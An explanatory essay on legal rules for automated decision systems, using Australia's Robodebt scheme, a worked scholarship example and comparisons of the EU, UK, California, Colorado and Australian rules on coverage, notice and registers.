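# Rules for the fair use of automated decision systems: transparency, contestability and accountability

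## What automated decisions are and why people proposed rules for them

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that an organisation uses to make, or help make, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems for loan applications, employers for job applications, welfare agencies for benefit claims, and universities for admissions and grants. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, names efficiency and restraint on public spending as a key reason governments automate. The people who proposed rules were mostly concerned with the person affected by the decision. That person may never learn that software played a part, and if they ask for reasons, they may find that nobody in the office can give any.

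The rules aim at fair use in the sense of treating people justly, not in the copyright sense. They mostly concern consequential decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, work, housing or a place to study. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, divides fairness into a substantive and a procedural part. Substantive fairness requires the result to be accurate, proportionate and free of discrimination. Procedural fairness concerns how the organisation reached that result, and includes openness, consistency, human oversight and a right to an explanation. People can be treated unfairly in either respect, for example when an organisation won't explain a correct refusal, or when it explains a wrong one well.

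### From data to outcome

Suppose a university awards scholarships with a program that computes

score = 0.5 × grades + 0.3 × test + 0.2 × attendance

with each item on a scale from 0 to 100, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 70. One applicant's record shows 72 for grades, 68 for the test and 50 for attendance. The score is 36 + 20.4 + 10 = 66.4, and the university refuses the scholarship.

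The example is invented and very simple, but it has all the steps of a real decision. People recorded the data, chose the weights that turn the data into a score, and set the threshold, perhaps with the budget in mind, that turns the score into a yes or a no. Each step can go wrong in different ways. If a teacher forgot to mark the register, the 50 is false, and so is the score calculated from it. If attendance has no bearing on who benefits from a scholarship, the formula is poor even when the data are perfect. If the threshold were 65, the same applicant with the same record would get the money.

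Responsibility is spread along the same chain. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses it to decide about people, here the university. The deployer usually has an official involved, who may have real power to depart from the score or may only send out the letter. Developers can also influence policy. If a company delivered the scholarship program with attendance preset at 0.2 and the university never touched the setting, the company in effect made part of the university's policy. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, raises the worry that when public bodies rely on privately built tools, the firms gain an influence over official decisions that is hard to see from outside.

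Software can also be used at different points in a decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter on government use, lists systems that make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend a result to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. Hungary's speeding fines are fully automatic, according to Láncos, but the notice must disclose this and tell the driver that they can request a full procedure before the authority. Carney uses a narrower definition, which excludes software that aids a human decision without effectively replacing it. The choice of definition matters because a recommendation that officials nearly always follow can settle a case as firmly as a fully automatic decision.

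### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The scholarship program is rule-based, meaning that a person wrote the formula. Anyone with the formula and the three numbers can check the result by hand.

In a machine-learned model, a training procedure sets the weights instead of a person. The developer gives it records of past applicants and their outcomes, and it finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. If earlier committees favoured applicants from certain schools, a model trained on their decisions will tend to favour those applicants too. Láncos cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case of biased data in a self-learning system. The authorities penalised, and often ruined, families that the system's risk profiles had marked as suspect, typically families from ethnic minorities.

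Some learned models are easy to follow. In Douglas's example, a decision tree for loans, one can trace an application from income and credit history to the decision. This isn't possible with larger models, so analysts use methods that estimate from the outside which inputs mattered. These estimates may not match what the model computed.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are among the models too complex to trace. A university might ask one to mark an applicant's personal statement out of 100. The criteria would be a few sentences of ordinary English, and how the model applied them would depend on a network that its developer trained on vast amounts of general text. The model will give reasons for its mark if asked, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it produced the mark. The university could also add that mark to its formula as a fourth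 term, so a single decision can combine all of these techniques.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which has become the standard warning about automated decisions, is a good reason to think that simple systems need rules as well as opaque ones, since its core calculation was a division sum.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to late 2019. It was aimed at people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of how the programme worked.

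The department compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared income by the fortnight, because Australian law sets benefits by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Employers reported a single total, often for the whole financial year. Where the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient didn't give a satisfactory explanation, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's real income.

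Suppose, with made-up amounts, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and lives on benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. The student earned nothing in the fortnights on benefits, so the agency paid exactly the right amount. But the averaged figures imply that it overpaid by A$175 in each of those 13 fortnights, so the system records a debt of A$2,275, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises that to A$2,502.50. The debt is fictitious even though the employer's total and the division are both correct. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

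Before Robodebt, the department already used data-matching to pick out about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. It also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the tax figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online.

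In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would usually average people's earnings. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Some of them had logged on and confirmed an accurate annual figure, with no warning that their answer would trigger the averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

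Carney reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. The Commission's overview gives A$1.751 billion as the value of debts written off, while Carney uses the same figure for refunds and write-offs combined. Recipients began a class action in November 2019, which led to a first settlement in 2020 and another in 2025. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the compensation under the 2025 settlement at A$475 million for about 125,000 people, due before the end of 2026. The harm was not only financial, and press reports from the first months of the full rollout included a young man's suicide.

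The scheme, which the Commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", lasted four years despite legal warnings and successful appeals. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints against government, reported that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited that report in reply to critics. Members of the appeals tribunal did set debts aside, because average income cannot be used to prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The scheme ended only in November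 2019, when the government settled a Federal Court case and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

Software was only part of the cause. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion, which better code would not have prevented. But automation applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anybody stopped it, and it removed the officials who used to notice when a figure made no sense.

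The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automation. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which affected people would have a clear path to review, departments' websites would explain in plain language that automation is used and how it works, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit these systems, including for fairness and bias.

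Notice means telling people that a system is or will be used. An explanation tells an affected person how the organisation reached a particular decision about them, and a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Recommendation 17.1 includes notice but not individual explanations, which is odd given how much trouble the unexplained debts caused. A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it and have it reconsidered. Human review means that a person with the authority to change the decision examines it.

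Those protections work case by case, which limits them. Under Robodebt, people won at the tribunal but the scheme continued. This limit has led to interest in duties that apply even if nobody complains. Accountability is an organisation's duty to answer for its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An impact assessment is a documented study, usually done before a system goes into use, of whom it may harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. A bias audit tests whether results differ between groups of people. Carney thinks Australia's reforms since the scandal have restored adequate routes for individual grievances but neglected system-wide harm.

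### Older than the scandals

All of these ideas predate 2015. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which set out a code of fair information practices. Under the code, no system of personal records should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organisation uses it, to correct it, and to prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable. The code covered records but included little about what happens after a computer is used to draw conclusions from them.

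France took that step in its data protection law of January 1978. The law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred administrations and private bodies from basing a decision that involved such a judgment solely on one. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation used the results against them. A right to contest the reasoning is stronger than a right to correct the record, because it would let the applicant in the scholarship case dispute the 0.2 as well as the 50.

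Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided that safeguards were in place. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, contains a similar rule in Article 22.

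In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron applied constitutional law to automated decisions. She observed that programmers who translate policy into code often change the policy unintentionally. In Colorado, they had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing about one person's case is poorly suited to correcting such errors, because the fault lies in a rule that nobody voted on or published. Citron therefore wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. Australian tribunal members faced much the same difficulty a decade later.

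### Who can make a rule stick

Proposals for fair use differ greatly in legal force. Binding law, such as the GDPR, gives people rights that a court or regulator can enforce. Official guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, or how a government wants its own departments to behave. Ignoring it is unwise but seldom unlawful in itself. Professional codes bind only the members of a profession. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but it can't overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. Declarations by campaigners, such as the Toronto Declaration that Amnesty International and Access Now launched in 2018, bind nobody and rely on persuasion. The word "declaration" in a title doesn't show who issued the document, because governments issue declarations too. The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles comes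 from the EU's own institutions, but it creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

A royal commission's recommendations aren't binding. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of them, at least in principle. (The Commission counted 57, but the other appears to be an unnumbered proposal on the secrecy of Cabinet documents.) This has not yet led to the law envisaged in recommendation 17.1. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General was leading a federal effort, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, from September 2026, reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards for automated decisions across departments. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the move to regulate fell short of a commitment.

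On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to fill the gap. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites a newer case as the reason for urgency, in which an algorithm made the final decisions on aged-care funding for most of a year and staff could not override results they thought were wrong. The bill would require the government to be open about where it uses automation, allow humans to override high-risk decisions, andreate a right to fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry in a parliamentary tracker, lists the bill as still before parliament, with no stage after the day it was introduced.

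## Which decisions the rules cover

Legislators usually use two tests to determine which decisions their rules on automation cover. The contribution test measures how much the machine adds to the decision, and the importance test measures how much the decision matters to the person affected. An organisation owes that person notice, reasons or a review only if the decision passes both. A music app that picks the next song by itself passes the contribution test but fails the importance test. A committee that discusses each scholarship applicant without an automated score fails the contribution test, however badly the applicant needs the money.

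Most of the disagreement is about how much an automated system must contribute to a decision for the rules to apply. An organisation can't change how much a refused loan matters to the applicant, but it can easily have an employee handle the score before the letter goes out, which may take the decision outside the rules.

### "Solely" automated: the European rule

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article isn't limited to AI, so it covers decisions made by a simple formula as well as those made by a neural network. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. European regulators' guidance from 2018 adds decisions on university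 admission.

The regulators read the "right not to be subject" as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it, and the EU's Court of Justice has since taken the same view. Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

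Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could escape it by having an employee click "approve" on every case, if that counted as human involvement. The regulators therefore count human involvement only if the employee has real influence on the result, including the authority to change it.

That still leaves cases where one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies these scores to banks. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If that argument had held, nobody would have had to explain the decision, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA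 had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice gave no figure for how strong the reliance must be, so a bank that departs from the score in a fifth of its cases can't be sure whether its reliance counts as strong.

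### Loosening the restriction in Britain and the EU

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is close to how European regulators already understood the old wording. The bigger change is that an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to take significant decisions automatically. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it tells people, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, are still subject to a restriction similar to the old one.

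The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, Article 22 would state that organisations may take them only if one of the same three exceptions applies. This rewording would not change which decisions are allowed. The change to the contract exception would matter more, because the exception would apply even if a human could have taken the decision. At present a lender has to argue that automation is necessary, and the amendment would remove the obvious objection that bank managers used to assess loans without it.

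The EU's data protection regulators published a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They objected most strongly to a different amendment, which would narrow the definition of personal data. That change would also affect automated decisions, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data outside the definition. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a new text.

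### "Substantially replace" in California

California and Colorado both have rules that apply from 1 January 2027, but they set very different tests for how much a system must contribute to a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's regulations cover technology that processes personal information and "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This definition brings California's test close to the European one, although "substantially" sounds looser than "solely".

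The regulations also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's law. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also covers nonprofits.

### "Materially influence" in Colorado

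The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to any output that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The Act may still apply when a human reads the whole file and makes the final choice.

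For importance, Colorado uses a list of seven domains:

- education enrolment or opportunity
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

A decision counts if it concerns someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of these. Prices and other terms also count if they are likely to limit or effectively deny access.

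Colorado's Act excludes many systems. It doesn't cover office software such as calculators, spell-checkers, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. It also excludes tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a human reader, and general-purpose chatbots, provided that nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. Other exclusions cover whole activities, including advertising, content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention. The fraud exclusion could be broad. The Dutch authorities used their childcare benefit profiles to look for suspected fraud, and a Colorado agency with a similar system could argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Act also has less effect on insurance and health care than its list of domains suggests, because insurers subject to Colorado's existing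 rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and health-care organisations under federal privacy law are largely exempt.

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two alternative drafts. Under the strict draft (Standard 1), a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, and the greater weight of other factors is not enough to make it so. Under the lenient draft (Standard 2), a factor may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

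Under both drafts, the department will presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding (or the system used it to filter what the decision-maker saw), and it agrees with the outcome. The organisation can then try to prove otherwise. Under the strict draft, it might show that the official recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score, or that another documented and consistently applied criterion, such as a minimum grade average, settled the case. Under the lenient draft, it can show that an official with the necessary authority and knowledge reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that organisations would find it easier to escape the Act under the lenient draft, given their current practices.

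### The scholarship in three set-ups

The university in the earlier example refuses anyone who scores below 70, and the applicant scored 66.4. The program could send the refusal letter by itself, an officer could approve the program's list without reading it, or an officer could read each file and treat the score as one factor among several.

| Law | Automatic refusal | List approved unread | File read, score one factor |
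|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered; unlawful without an exception | Same | Not covered, unless the score in practice settles the result |
| UK, 2025 Act | Covered; lawful with safeguards | Same | Not covered |
| California | Covered, if the rules reach the college and the scholarship | Same | Not covered, if the officer meets the three-part test |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Strict draft: covered. Lenient draft: depends on the weight of the score |

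Under the GDPR, the university would struggle to justify an automatic refusal. It could ask applicants for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants have little freedom to say no if doing so loses them their chance of the money. A national law authorising the procedure would be a safer basis. In the UK, the university could go ahead without such a law. But if it changed the formula to treat absences for illness differently, it would be using health data, and the restriction for sensitive data would apply.

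California's rules might not apply to any of the three set-ups. The state's consumer privacy law covers commercial businesses, so it doesn't apply to a public university. A commercial college may be covered, but the regulations define the education category as admission, credentials, and suspension or expulsion, and a scholarship isn't obviously any of these. Colorado's position is clearer because its draft rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), use the reduction or termination of a student's scholarship as an example. A general standard such as "similarly significantly affects" can cover a scholarship that a list omits, but it leaves the university unsure whether a book grant of 50 euros counts.

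Colorado's presumption fits an officer who reads the files better than one who doesn't, which is an odd gap in a rule meant to catch heavy reliance on software. It depends on the decision-maker having reviewed the output, or having seen only what the output let through. Under the strict draft, an organisation can even rebut it with evidence that the decision-maker "did not view" the output, and the university could argue this about an officer who signed a list without reading it. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the score plainly determined the outcome and the Act's own definition covers that without any presumption.

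The laws differ most when an officer reads the rest of the application as well as the score. Suppose the officer looks at the 66.4, reads the references and the personal statement, and refuses. In the EU, the UK and California, the applicant has no rights under these rules, even though the same officer might have said yes without the score. Colorado's strict draft protects the applicant because the score was more than a trivial factor. Under the lenient draft, protection depends on the officer's reasoning. The Act applies if the score counted as much as the rest of the file, but the university can probably rebut the presumption if the references were very bad and the score merely agreed with them.

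Reading the files may not be enough in the EU either. If the officer reads every file but still refuses everyone who scores below 70, the score itself would probably count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

Colorado has not yet resolved the SCHUFA problem. The Department of Law acknowledged in its notice that the Act doesn't expressly address organisations that rely on a system someone else operates. It asked, for example, whether the duties should fall on a staffing agency that runs the software or on the employer that relies on the result.

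### A wide trigger or a narrow one

The main argument for applying the rules broadly is that narrow rules encourage organisations to add token human involvement to avoid them. Regulators can say that token involvement doesn't count, but someone then has to prove what an officer actually did, and the applicant is poorly placed to do so. If the law requires notice only when no human was really involved, a university that claims real involvement sends no notice, and the applicant may never learn that there was a score.

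In October 2026, the American advocacy group EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed Colorado's draft rules as a step forward but warned that organisations can use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams made the same complaint about many of the draft rules at the public hearing.

Business groups want the trigger narrower. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that "non-de minimis" is a far lower threshold than California's, and that it could disrupt routine operations and leave companies with different rules in each state. An employer whose recruiters pass California's three-part test owes applicants nothing under California's rules, but with the same recruiters it may still be covered by Colorado's Act. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted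 Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's guide, notes that the presumption would apply whenever a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the most careful case against the presumption. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, which happens more often as the tool becomes more accurate. Crenshaw added that the presumption weakens the incentive to have a human review decisions at all.

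This reasoning is sound up to a point. An officer who agrees with the score in 90 files out of 100 may be following it, or both may be good at spotting weak applications. Hiding the score in a random sample of files would show which. If the officer's decisions then matched the score in only 75 files out of 100, the score was evidently influencing the officer in a fair number of cases. If they still matched in 90, the Chamber would have a point about that officer.

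But the presumption can be rebutted, and an organisation can easily avoid it by having reviewers write down their view before they open the score. It mostly affects reviewers who look at the score first, and they often can't tell how far it swayed them. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation, which designed the procedure and keeps the records. Under Robodebt, the people with the least information bore that burden, with bad results.

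The better argument for a narrow trigger is the burden a broad one creates. An organisation that doesn't want to document its reviewers' independence will treat every refusal as covered and send everyone a notice, including people whose result the software didn't affect. If most notices are irrelevant in this way, people will stop reading them. Colorado's exclusions for office software remove the most absurd cases, but they don't cover a résumé ranker that recruiters glance at and ignore. It is hard to say how heavy the burden would be, and Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate.

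One of the Chamber's proposals goes too far. The Chamber asked the department to confirm that the rules don't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds and if-then rules, on the grounds that these tools exercise no discretion of their own. That would exempt the scholarship formula, as well as a scheme like Robodebt, whose averaging was a fixed rule.

Businesses largely got what they wanted in the choice between the drafts. According to Crenshaw, the department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the lenient standard but kept the presumption that the Chamber wanted removed.

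### Colorado's law before its start date

Colorado's earlier law, Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, was broader. It applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a lower bar than "materially influence", because the system only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it. The earlier law also imposed a duty of reasonable care and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules* points out that the 2026 Act omits all three.

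The old law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block it on constitutional grounds. On 24 April, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with both to pause the law. A federal magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order protects companies from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the bill's history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

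Whether the pause carries over to the new Act is unclear. The order concerned the 2024 law, but Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the joint motion, in which Weiser also said he intended not to enforce "any legislation replacing or amending" that law until the rulemaking had ended. Under that wording, the restraint would end once the final rules are out. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended, but the article isn't strong evidence because it wrongly says the new Act includes impact assessments.

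The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. The department held its hearing on 26 October, and the final version had apparently not appeared by early December. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department gave only an assurance that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

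That assurance may not last, because Weiser is leaving office and his promise of leniency doesn't bind his successor. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed him. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue, so Griswold will decide how strictly to enforce it in its first years. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

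## Being told that a system is used

When the rules cover a decision, an organisation's first duty is usually to notify people that it uses an automated system, and often to tell them what the system does. In the scholarship example, the university can give every applicant the same notice before they apply, but it can explain a decision only after making it.

Robodebt shows why people need to know what role a system plays, as well as that it exists. A statement that the department used computers to check income would have been true, but it wouldn't have warned recipients about the averaging.

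### Two notices for the same scholarship

The regulations of the CPPA (2026), California's privacy agency, require a "pre-use notice". A business must show the notice prominently, when or before it collects the data, through the channel it mainly uses to deal with people. The notice must name the specific decision, and a generic phrase like "to make a significant decision" is not enough.

California's rules may not cover scholarships, but suppose that they do, and that a commercial college lets its program send out the refusals. The notice might read:

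> We use a computer program to decide who receives our scholarships. It calculates a score out of 100 from your grades, your test result and your attendance record. The score is the only factor, and we refuse applicants who score below 70. No member of staff reviews the score before we decide. You can opt out online or by telephone. A committee will then read your application and decide without a score. You can also use the same form or number to ask how the program used your information. The law forbids us to retaliate against you for using these rights.

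The Colorado General Assembly settled for much less. A university there must disclose that it uses the technology in a decision affecting the applicant, and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice close to the point of interaction is enough, even if it is only a link. The scholarship page might carry this:

> We use automated decision-making technology in deciding who receives scholarships. For more information, write to the financial aid office.

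The difference matters if the applicant's attendance figure is 50 because a teacher forgot to mark the register. In California the applicant learns that attendance counts and can check the record before the college calculates anything. In Colorado the applicant has no reason to check it until the refusal arrives. The university then has 30 days to describe the decision and the program's part in it, and to explain how the applicant can ask which kinds of data the program used.

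Colorado also lets education providers give notice through the channels they already use under FERPA, the federal law on student records, so universities don't need a second procedure. But FERPA protects people who attend or have attended an institution, and a notice sent only through those channels might not reach applicants who haven't enrolled.

California's opt-out is weaker than the sample suggests. A business can withhold it if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, and the notice then describes the appeal. For admissions and hiring, the business does not have to offer either if it uses the system solely to assess how well someone would perform in the course or job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The notice then only has to identify the exception.

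A Californian business may also combine several uses in one notice. One of the CPPA's examples is a notice telling new students about software that screens their work for plagiarism and software that marks their exams. A student accused of plagiarism in their final year may have received their only notice about the software at enrolment.

### Europe's two duties

In the EU, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require notice. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, and the organisation must give notice at that time. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as the university would if a testing board sent it the test result. It then generally has a month at most to give notice, and it can sometimes skip the notice, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort. Under both articles, an organisation that takes decisions of the kind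 Article 22 covers must disclose this, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person. A European applicant would probably read much the same information about grades, tests and attendance as a Californian applicant, but usually inside a longer privacy notice and without the offer to opt out.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act covers more decisions but requires less information. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to it. The duty therefore applies even if an officer reads every file, but it doesn't require organisations to explain the system's logic. It wouldn't cover the scholarship formula, because the Act doesn't treat rules written entirely by people as AI, and the annex lists admissions but not scholarships.

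The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. The AI Act's separate rule on chatbots did take effect in August. Applicants must therefore be able to tell that the admissions office's chatbot is a machine, but the Act doesn't yet require the university to tell them that a model ranked their applications.

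### A line in the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to Australia's Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. People are less likely to see this form of notice than any other.

The duty covers a wide range of decisions. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that it applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must also be reasonably capable of being expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. The scholarship decision would probably still be covered if an officer read the file after the program scored it. The duty applies to every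 such decision made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

The required disclosure contains little detail. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* says it must cover the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions for which they do something substantially and directly related to the decision. A university could comply with one sentence saying that a program uses academic and attendance records to decide on scholarships. It wouldn't have to mention the formula or the threshold, or point the sentence out to applicants. The regulator does check privacy policies, and MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* describes a 2026 compliance review, with penalties of up to A$66,000.

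A similar duty in Australia has had discouraging results. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises a study led by University of Sydney researchers, which found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative.

### Public registers

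A register describes many systems in one public place, but it doesn't tell people when a system has affected them. They have to search it themselves, with some idea of which office to look under. Most governments don't keep a mandatory register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government but only three reported a mandatory register of uses.

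The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the record template, which has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that records became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and their arm's-length bodies, and that 125 were public by April 2026. Das and Guha counted 133 in the summer.

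The same article says the government met its target of publishing every record due from departments by the end of 2025. But the target covered only the tools that departments had themselves identified by March 2025 and left out their associated public bodies. Universities are outside the mandatory scheme, so the scholarship program wouldn't have to appear.

The Dutch register is much larger. It opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), a news report for local officials. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, and Das and Guha found 1,507 a few weeks later. Only 41 of the 1,450 entries on the dashboard were high-risk AI systems. Another 653 were "impactful algorithms", a category that includes quite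 simple tools, such as a decision tree the health inspectorate uses to prioritise new care providers.

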